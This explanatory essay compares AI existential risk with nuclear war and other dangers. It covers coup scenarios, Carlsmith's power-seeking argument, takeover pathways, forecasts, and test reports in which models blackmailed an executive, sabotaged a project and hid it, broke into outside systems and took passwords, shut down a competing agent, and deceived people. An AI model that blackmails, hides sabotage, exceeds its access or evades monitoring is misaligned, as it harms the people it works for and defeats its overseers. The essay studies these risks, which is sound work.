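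Jensen and colleagues found that the answers were often unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and not on others. The models picked a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap might reflect the countries' real policies, since some states threaten early nuclear use. The effect of language is harder to justify. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same imaginary conflict, in which only their side had nuclear weapons, and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

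These experiments don't give a probability of war. The models are all older than the best ones of December 2026. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, although in an earlier US–China game without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The experiments are better evidence that the advice is unreliable than that it is aggressive. The same system can give the opposite advice a minute later, and a leader who asks only once will not discover this.

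### New weapons and a race to build AI

Existing warheads could kill billions of people but probably not everyone. A war with weapons that AI helped to invent might not have that limit. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, ranks war as the biggest threat among the existential risks that come from human decisions about AI. He wrote the report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst possible futures, and it leaves out AI takeovers. It sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might transform them:

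- Near term: biological weapons and cyberattacks
- Intermediate: autonomous drones, automated strategic command, and faster weapons research
- Long term: advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons (weapons made of microscopic machines) and weapons in orbit

Martin's example is a "60-Second War", in which a dispute over Taiwan and advanced AI ends with drone swarms, engineered diseases and new kinds of nuclear weapon. He rates the severity of AI-driven war as high and its plausibility as moderate, and says his scores rest on intuition. The long-term items are speculative, since nobody has built a nanoweapon. The ranking makes sense even without them, because great powers already have the money and laboratories, and routinely prepare for war.

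The race to build such systems could itself start a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States and China raced to build AI as able as people, each would run three risks: the rival could win, the race could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of what they built. The danger of war comes partly from the difficulty of measuring a rival's AI. Governments can't count AI systems as they count missiles, and tests of what AI can do are imprecise, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also attack if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and the two countries could already go to war over the island.

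Rendall and colleagues give several good reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over this. Most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Bombing a nuclear power's data centers to stop work that looks harmless would be an extraordinary gamble, and cyberattacks might not stop the work. It is also unclear whether China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, concludes that the story of a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel it has to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. AI could also make peace easier to keep, for instance by helping to monitor arms control agreements.

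People who favor an AI race often say that the winner will rule the world. LawAI, a legal research group, argues in an article that this depends on nuclear deterrence. If AI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, because the loser can still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are real limits to what the United States can force Russia to do. If AI does break deterrence, other nuclear powers will take great risks to restore it, whoever is ahead. This is a strong argument against racing. But deterrence between governments does not protect people whose own government, or someone inside it, uses AI against them.

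### Taking power without supporters

In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide.

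1. Nobody can seize or hold power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to run the country.
2. Some of those people may refuse, and a plotter has to reckon with that in advance.
3. AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could take over much of their work, with robots for the physical part.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person.
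5. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power without winning over many human supporters, even in an established democracy.

A head of state could replace troops with machines that are openly loyal only to him. An AI company's chief might build hidden loyalties into military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. That would still be misuse, because the robots would be doing what their maker wanted. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power gradually.

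Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview about the report, describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on his power. The third route requires no fighting, and elected leaders have often taken it without AI.

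The argument also applies to whole populations over the longer term. According to the 80,000 Hours show notes, industrial countries needed educated citizens to stay competitive, which helped democracy. If machines do most of the work and fighting, a government loses a practical reason to keep its people healthy, educated and content.

### Objections to the coup argument

The second step has less historical support than the story of 1991 suggests. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. The organizers of the Rwandan genocide found plenty of willing killers. The need for human cooperation is an unreliable check on tyrants, so AI would remove less protection than the argument supposes. But it does stop some of them, and nobody can count the plots that people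 gave up because they doubted the army would obey.

No country is close to replacing its soldiers with machines, and the machines would still need people to fuel and repair them. This is a good reason to think the danger isn't immediate. But a coup requires only enough force in the capital for a few days, and each job that AI takes over reduces the number of people who could stop it by refusing to take part.

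The fourth step is the easiest to prevent. Developers could train AI systems to put the law above their boss's orders, and to refuse to help with a coup just as they refuse to help make a virus. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to adopt such rules, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. If courts, parliament and rival companies had AI as good as the plotter's, they could use it to resist a coup.

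Wider access to AI makes coups harder, but it also makes it easier for a terrorist to get hold of a dangerous model. This is a clear example of Ngo's complaint that "misuse" covers threats that call for opposite policies. A compromise seems possible, since a model can be shared with a few courts and watchdogs without being published for anyone to download. A coup plotter who has replaced every human guard with AI has nobody left to help him if the AI's goals differ from his.

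### How long a dictatorship could last

Martin is less worried about tyranny than about war. He rates the severity of a stable worldwide totalitarian state as moderate to high but its plausibility as low, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarian rule seems more likely. He does describe one route to it that well-meaning people might take. Governments might need mass surveillance to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI, as Bostrom suggests for black balls, and then keep it for other purposes.

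Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, his guards turned on him, the people revolted or a foreign army invaded. AI could reduce most of these threats. Machines built to obey a ruler don't mutiny, surveillance can catch plotters early, and an AI system could go on enforcing his orders after his death. Foreign armies would remain a threat unless the dictator ruled the whole world or had nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence, which stops one country from conquering all the others, would also protect a tyrant at home, as it probably helps protect the Kim family in North Korea.

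AI could make a dictatorship last much longer without making it permanent. A dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of surviving for a century. If AI cut that yearly chance to 1 in 1,000, the dictatorship would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A permanent dictatorship would need a yearly chance of falling very close to zero, and nobody knows whether AI could lower it that far. A thousand years of tyranny would be dreadful, but not an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered.

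A sufficiently bad dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, even if nobody died in the takeover and every AI system involved did exactly as its owner said. A ranking by expected deaths would leave out such a bloodless takeover entirely. Superintelligent agents are therefore not the only threat to humanity's whole future, but the AI used in a takeover would still have to be extremely capable. The systems that Davidson and colleagues have in mind outdo top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and today's chatbots and coding agents would not be enough. The same few companies might therefore produce both a dictator's obedient AI and a superintelligence with its own aims within a few years of each other.

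## The argument that autonomous superintelligence is a danger of another kind

A dictator with an obedient AI is still a person, so his enemies can bargain with him or wait for him to die. The other fear is that AI systems will take power for themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out the argument for this fear in six premises, so that readers who reject the conclusion can say which premise they reject. Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

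He contrasts a hostile AI with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to dodge the cleanup crew. An AI agent with unwanted aims might try to do both, perhaps with more skill than the people containing it. Slightly condensed, his argument runs:

1. People will build AI agents that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
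2. Some of these agents will have aims that nobody wanted them to have.
3. Those aims will give them reasons to gain power over people.
4. People will fail to stop them.
5. People will lose control for good, and this will be an existential catastrophe.

The agents don't need to hate anyone to be dangerous. They don't need to be superintelligent either, since many agents that are each somewhat better than people at the relevant tasks might be enough.

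### Whether anyone will build them

In 2021, Carlsmith could still imagine an economy that ran on narrow programs, with few systems making their own plans. He wrote that it would be a real comfort if planning agents turned out not to be especially useful. Companies now sell such agents to do whole jobs, including AI research.

The best evidence on how fast AI development is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human researchers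 still direct the work. Those with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of the pace of progress, unless they overestimate their productivity or something other than their labor limits progress.

METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so they were probably not looking for an excuse to announce one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help.) But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

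Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work a great deal. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They now give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up one company's research, so the forecast and METR's finding are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

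One objection is that benchmarks measure tasks whose answers can be checked. Political campaigns and wars offer few chances to practise and no correct answers to learn from, so AI might become superhuman at programming years before it is capable of taking over a country. People could also decide not to build such systems, though so far the companies have delayed them by only weeks. The usual objection used to be that progress was running out, but that argument is now weaker because it is out of date. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued in 2025 that language models no longer showed the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023, and that GPT-4.5, then new, made up answers about 37% of the time.

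### Where unwanted aims could come from

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examines two ways training could produce an aim nobody wanted. One is specification gaming, in which a system does what its developers reward instead of what they meant. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. A more harmful case was an American healthcare program that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how sick the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.

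The other way is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an aim that fits its training perfectly but later leads it to do something unintended. Researchers trained a program on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the program still went to the corner. Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming but only weak evidence for goal misgeneralization, all of it from demonstrations. She also noted that researchers could see only the program's behavior, so nobody could tell whether it had an aim at all or just a habit.

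OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a partial way around that difficulty in a July 2026 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's attempts and the training strengthened whatever scored well. Normally a model that aims to help its users behaves like one that aims for a good score. To separate the two, the researchers taught each version that the grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers would prefer another. The later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

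This is better evidence of a learned aim than the boat example, because the model's behavior followed its beliefs about what the grader would reward. But the run left out safety training, and o3 is now an old model. Aiming for good scores also doesn't obviously give a model a reason to overthrow anyone. Such a model may behave very well as long as people control the grader and can tell good work from bad, but it might not if it could take control of the grader itself.

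Developers can train some bad behavior away. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in a 2025 test set in an imaginary company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its training, and several newer models never did it. Anthropic cautioned that the newer models might know about the test and that the improvement might not carry over to other situations. A follow-up study that summer tried different scenarios, and in one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. The researchers had picked scenarios that were likely to produce failures, so these results don't show how often models misbehave in everyday use. They do suggest that developers are fixing misbehavior case by case, which works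 only for the cases they find.

### From an aim to a search for power

Most misaligned systems would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI running an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends power to town A but wrongly leaves out town B. This could do a lot of harm, but engineers would notice and replace the system, because it is not trying to get more computers or to stop them from replacing it.

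He thinks a capable planner would often go further because some things are useful for nearly any aim, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present aims, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Whether an AI's aim is to prove theorems or to sell shoes, more computers would help it and being switched off would stop it.

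OpenAI saw a small version of this in an experiment where two teams of simulated players played hide-and-seek. The players were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to grab movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because whoever controlled the blocks tended to win. Hadshar also cites mathematical proofs that, in simplified settings, keeping one's options open is the best strategy for most possible goals.

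The proofs are less alarming than they sound. They cover goals taken from the whole range of possible goals, but developers don't choose a system's training at random, so what is true of most possible goals may not hold for the goals that training produces. The argument also applies only to agents that care about what happens over months or years. An agent that cares only about finishing a task by lunchtime gains little from trying to take over the world, which would be slow, risky and likely to get it switched off. However, companies do want agents that can run long projects.

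In 2023 Hadshar found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Since then, agents have broken into other companies' computers and taken passwords to get through a test, which is a very modest form of power-seeking. In an Anthropic experiment where several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competitor, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. These agents sought access for their current tasks. Nobody has caught an agent building up power for later use, but one that did so competently would be hard to catch.

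### Whether people could stop them

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its own models' misalignment to be low, up from "very low" in February. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its defenses would prevent a catastrophe. It lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may have abilities they don't show, may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and may change suddenly as they grow.

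METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They think so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing.

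An AI system that is safe because it is weak stops being safe when it gets stronger. In its other investigation, METR found that Anthropic's models are getting stronger about twice as fast as they used to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar judgment about AI research. It found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The most capable models are also getting harder to oversee, because they can do more of their reasoning where people can't read it.

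The best reason to expect people to succeed is that they get to practice on weaker systems. The incidents of 2026 embarrassed several companies but killed no one, and Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access in its internal tests. People also own the computers and can use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

How much this helps depends on how quickly people notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The company's first search found three. It found the fourth, from January 2026, in August, while collecting records to share with METR. That seven-month delay did not matter for a minor break-in by a model that thought it was in a simulation, but it might matter a great deal if the intruder was using the time to prepare. A system clever enough to see that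 an early failure would expose it might also wait, and people would then have no smaller failures to learn from before the serious one.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Skeptics often complain that nobody explains how AI would cause human extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that warnings of extinction are mostly vague and lack concrete steps from present systems to catastrophe. People who believe the warnings sometimes reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner can be sure because champions have beaten a great many beginners, and there is no such record of superintelligence defeating people.

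Three RAND researchers tried to supply the steps in 2025. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, too scattered and too adaptable. They ignored the question of whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. One of them, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

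| Route | What the AI would do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world | Probably not extinction: too few warheads, and too little soot |
| Pathogens | Design and spread several very deadly diseases at once | Plausible, but the AI would also have to reach isolated survivors |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Make a few hundred million tonnes of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide | Possible: no part of the Earth would stay livable |

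Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The gases would not leave survivors in this way, because they stay in the air for centuries or longer and people could not escape them anywhere. But making them would be an enormous undertaking. The world now emits roughly 9,000 tonnes a year of sulfur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of them, so 300 million tonnes is over 30,000 years' worth of emissions. Someone would presumably notice production on that scale.

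The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to hunt down the survivors after society collapsed

They thought an AI with all four was possible, and that developers might create one unintentionally. So they could not confirm their reassuring hypothesis, although they judged every route extremely difficult and found none that could happen by accident. Ordinary global warming did not qualify, even if AI made it worse.

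### Control without extinction

Carlsmith argues that people will lose power to AI, not that everyone will be killed. Taking power is in some ways easier than killing everyone. An AI that wanted control would have to deal with the governments, armies and companies able to switch it off, but it would not have to find the last 800,000 people in their valleys and bunkers.

Two of RAND's four requirements then become much weaker. The AI no longer needs to aim at extinction, only at something people would interfere with. It also no longer needs to survive without people, because it could keep them working in its power stations. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with about 1,000 senior civil servants and some 75,000 British soldiers. It could do this because far more Indians worked for the government than fought it. British rule killed a great many people but didn't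 depend on killing most of them.

The comparison also gives some reason for hope, because British rule ended. Unlike an AI that had killed everyone, an AI that relies on human labor has to keep controlling people who might strike, sabotage it or build a rival. Carlsmith's argument requires the loss of control to be permanent, so the AI would have to hold power indefinitely or replace its workers with machines before they revolted.

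Some people doubt that losing control would be so bad, since machines might govern better than the governments they replaced. Carlsmith objects to a handover that AI systems beyond human control impose on people. He does not assume that humans should always keep power, and he thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern. But by assumption, the developers of such a system would have failed to give it the aims they wanted, so it would rule kindly only by luck, and people could not vote it out if it ruled badly.

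### Comparison with a skilled human attacker

People who call superintelligence a different kind of danger usually mean that it would adapt to its opponents' actions, that humanity would get no second chance, that it would not need human helpers, and that the threat would never end. The threat from a virus also persists to some extent, while a nuclear meltdown has hardly any of these features. A capable human enemy with AI tools is harder to distinguish from superintelligence on these grounds.

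Adaptation distinguishes a hostile AI from climate change and radioactive fallout, but not from misuse, because human attackers adapt too. In the Second World War, for example, bomber crews changed their tactics as air defenses improved. An AI could adapt faster and in thousands of copies at once, which may be decisive in a fight over computer networks but matters less for tasks that require physical construction.

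The lack of a second attempt isn't unique to AI either. Nobody would get to try again after an engineered disease that killed everyone, and few would after an all-out nuclear war. AI is unusual in being hard to rehearse for. A government can test its warning radar under nearly the conditions of a real attack. A developer can test whether a model behaves well when it has no chance of taking over, but can't safely find out how it behaves when it has a good chance. In one way, though, AI is easier to investigate than any human plotter, because investigators can rerun its behaviour in simulation and change the facts. The UK's AI Security Institute could do this as often as it liked with Mythos 5's attack.

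Nearly every tyrant and terrorist in history has needed human helpers, so an AI that needed none would be something new. AI systems still need people to generate their electricity, make their chips and replace their broken parts, and until robots can do this work, an AI that killed its helpers would soon stop running. An AI can, however, pay or deceive helpers who don't know whom they are working for. And if machines can ever do all the work, a human dictator who owns them will need other people as little as an autonomous AI would.

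The threat from a human attacker ends when he dies, gives up or gets what he wants. Software doesn't age, and a single hidden copy could start again years later, though running a large model takes a lot of computing power, which is harder to hide than a file. A dictator's obedient AI could also outlast him, so the threat could continue indefinitely even if the AI had no aims of its own.

None of the four features is unique to autonomous AI, but a terrorist with a chatbot has at most one or two of them, and a misaligned superintelligence could have all four. The closest human equivalent would be a ruler who commanded an obedient superintelligence. People could still threaten, bribe or persuade him, and he would need air and food, so he would have some interest in keeping the Earth livable. Aum Shinrikyo's leader shows that a few people care little even about that. A misaligned superintelligence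 would have no human in charge whose fears and needs anyone could appeal to. This is a difference in kind, but only if the system is so capable that people can't turn it off.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that whole view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They argue that even when invention is quick, turning inventions into products and changing how organizations work takes time. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings. In risky fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.

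They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system may be brilliant and still have no authority to move money or launch anything, and people can keep it that way with the tools they use on other dangerous machinery, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They find the usual story of an AI that follows its orders to an absurd extreme implausible, because a system with so little common sense would fail at many smaller jobs long before anybody gave it an important one. They regard catastrophic misalignment as much more speculative than misuse or accidents, and they would rather make society more resilient to shocks of every kind.

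Electricity spread slowly partly because factories had to be redesigned to use it. That history is a good guide to how soon AI will run hospitals, but a worse one to its adoption in AI research, where the inventors are the first users and have no factories to redesign. Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading unusually fast, and that many people use it at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. Slow adoption also limits only the power that people choose to give AI, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's permission.

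The systems that Carlsmith fears have plenty of common sense. They understand what people want but pursue something else, and they might do small jobs well because failing would keep them from being given large ones. Nothing like this had happened at scale by December 2026, and the agents that did misbehave carelessly wrote down that they knew they were breaking the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about permissions. In every takeover scenario, the AI has to get control of computers, money or machines, so each restriction on access to them makes a takeover less likely, whoever is right about superintelligence.

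### A long chain of assumptions

A simpler objection is that the argument has too many steps. If six things all have to go wrong and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them do is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 50% each, it is under 2%. So someone can find every step fairly plausible and still be right to doubt the conclusion.

Carlsmith did this calculation himself in 2021, for events up to 2070.

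| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such agents at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
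| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

He raised the total to more than 10% a year later. Each probability in the middle column assumes that everything above it has already happened. This matters because a skeptic who estimates each step on its own and multiplies the results will get too low an answer if the steps have a common cause.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control, and that each of six steps towards disaster is 90% likely if they are hard to control and 10% likely if they are easy to control. The chance of all six steps happening is then 53% in the first case and practically zero in the second, which averages to about 27%. Multiplying the average chance of each step, 50%, gives only 1.6%, because that method ignores the steps' tendency to happen together or not at all.

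The chain also describes only one route to disaster. If three unrelated routes each had a 5% chance of ending in the same disaster, the chance of it happening by at least one of them would be 14%. The total is lower if the routes share a step, such as somebody building a superintelligence, because none of them can happen without it. Safety can also depend on several things all going right. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their most powerful system under control, and one failure is enough for disaster, the chance that all ten succeed is only 60%.

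An argument whose individual steps are weak is still weak, and the number of steps depends partly on how the argument is presented. Anyone could split "people will fail to stop them" into ten smaller failures, give each an 80% chance and arrive at 11% without learning anything new about AI. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, to check whether the longer list had lowered his answer.

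## What forecasters and surveys say, and how far to trust them

Carlsmith's estimate, initially 5% and later more than 10%, is one philosopher's judgment about one danger. Other people have also estimated the risk of AI catastrophe, and some estimated the risk of nuclear war or engineered diseases at the same time.

The best-known estimates are in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions) tried to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a smaller follow-up in 2023 between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, first ran in 2016.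 *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 specialists in AI risk. The newest figure is Evan Hubinger's, from the dispute that followed Coxon's resignation.

| Date | Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | Unaligned AI 1 in 10; engineered pandemics 1 in 30; nuclear war 1 in 1,000; climate change 1 in 1,000 |
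| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Nuclear war 4%; AI 2.13%; engineered pathogens 0.8% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | The same | 2100 | AI 12% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | AI 0.38%; nuclear war 0.074%; engineered pathogens 0.01% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | The same | 2100 | AI 3% |
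| 2023 | The two sides in Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Worried side 20%; skeptics 0.12% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power, from AI | No date | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
| Late 2025 | Specialists in Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Weapons and cyberattacks 21%; misalignment about 17% |
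| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | 2036 | More than 10% |

Most of these figures are now history. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The estimates also cover very different events. Ord's includes a permanent dictatorship established without bloodshed, which the tournament's excludes. The 2025 panel's threshold is 800 times lower than the tournament's when measured in deaths, and a wave of cyberattacks could meet it without killing anyone. The panel's 21% estimate is therefore compatible with a very low chance of anything like a nuclear war.

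### Ord's century

Ord's figures are his own judgments after studying each danger, and they allow for the precautions he expects people to take. He warns that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for AI is three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI is still about ten times as likely to lead to existential catastrophe. His ranking of AI above engineered pandemics is less secure, because errors of that size could reverse it.

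Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change are so low because he counts only disasters from which humanity never recovers. He could think a nuclear war quite likely this century and still put the risk of such a disaster from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. Someone who cites him to show that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war is using the measure that makes nuclear war look least dangerous.

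### How the tournament worked

The tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate and existential risk generally. In the first of four stages, each person forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. In the third, the organizers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

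Because no one would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, the organizers rewarded accurate answers to short-range questions and arguments that other participants found persuasive. For the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what the other participants will say. The hope is that people trying to predict a thoughtful group's answer will reason much as they would if they were trying to predict the truth.

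The two groups ranked the risks of catastrophe in opposite orders. The superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. The AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of doing so, while the tournament's nuclear experts gave nuclear war 8%. The two expert figures come from different people, though, and each group may overestimate the danger it studies.

Superforecasters and experts both ranked AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the experts' estimates, 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, have nearly the same ratio. Ord and the superforecasters agree less about the ratios between dangers than the Forecasting Research Institute says. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, and he ranks engineered pandemics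 far above nuclear war, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear war higher.

The discussions hardly changed anyone's mind, despite the prizes. People who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament may therefore have partly measured how dangerous people think the world is in general.

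### The forecasts as deaths per year

The tournament asked about both catastrophe and extinction, so its medians give a rough minimum for expected deaths. The table below counts eight billion deaths for extinction and 800 million for any lesser catastrophe, the lowest number that qualifies as one. It then averages the total over the 78 years to 2100.

| Who and what | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths per year, at least |
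|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 570,000 |
| Superforecasters on nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 480,000 |
| Superforecasters on engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 90,000 |
| AI experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 4 million |
| Nuclear experts on nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 1.3 million |

The superforecasters' estimates imply that AI and nuclear war are about equally dangerous, each with expected deaths close to the half a million a year already caused by heat. No published forecast comes closer to supporting the claim that AI is "as dangerous as" nuclear war and climate change.

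But this result depends heavily on its assumptions. About two-thirds of the AI total comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction. If we keep the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe but assume AI can't kill everyone, the AI total falls to about 220,000 deaths a year, roughly half the nuclear figure. The nuclear total could also be far too low, since billions of people starve in the worst famine simulations and the table allows for only 800 million deaths.

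Hubinger's 10% chance in ten years is about 1% a year, some 200 times the superforecasters' average yearly chance of extinction from AI. It amounts to 80 million expected deaths a year. If he is right, AI is far more dangerous than nuclear war and climate change by every measure except deaths so far.

He works on the problem and knows much more than the forecasters could have known in 2022. But the 10% figure is one employee's view, posted during a public quarrel. He also regards the risk from present models as low, so nearly all of the 10% depends on superintelligence arriving within the decade.

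### What AI researchers think

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. The median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the survey as its standard for comparison.

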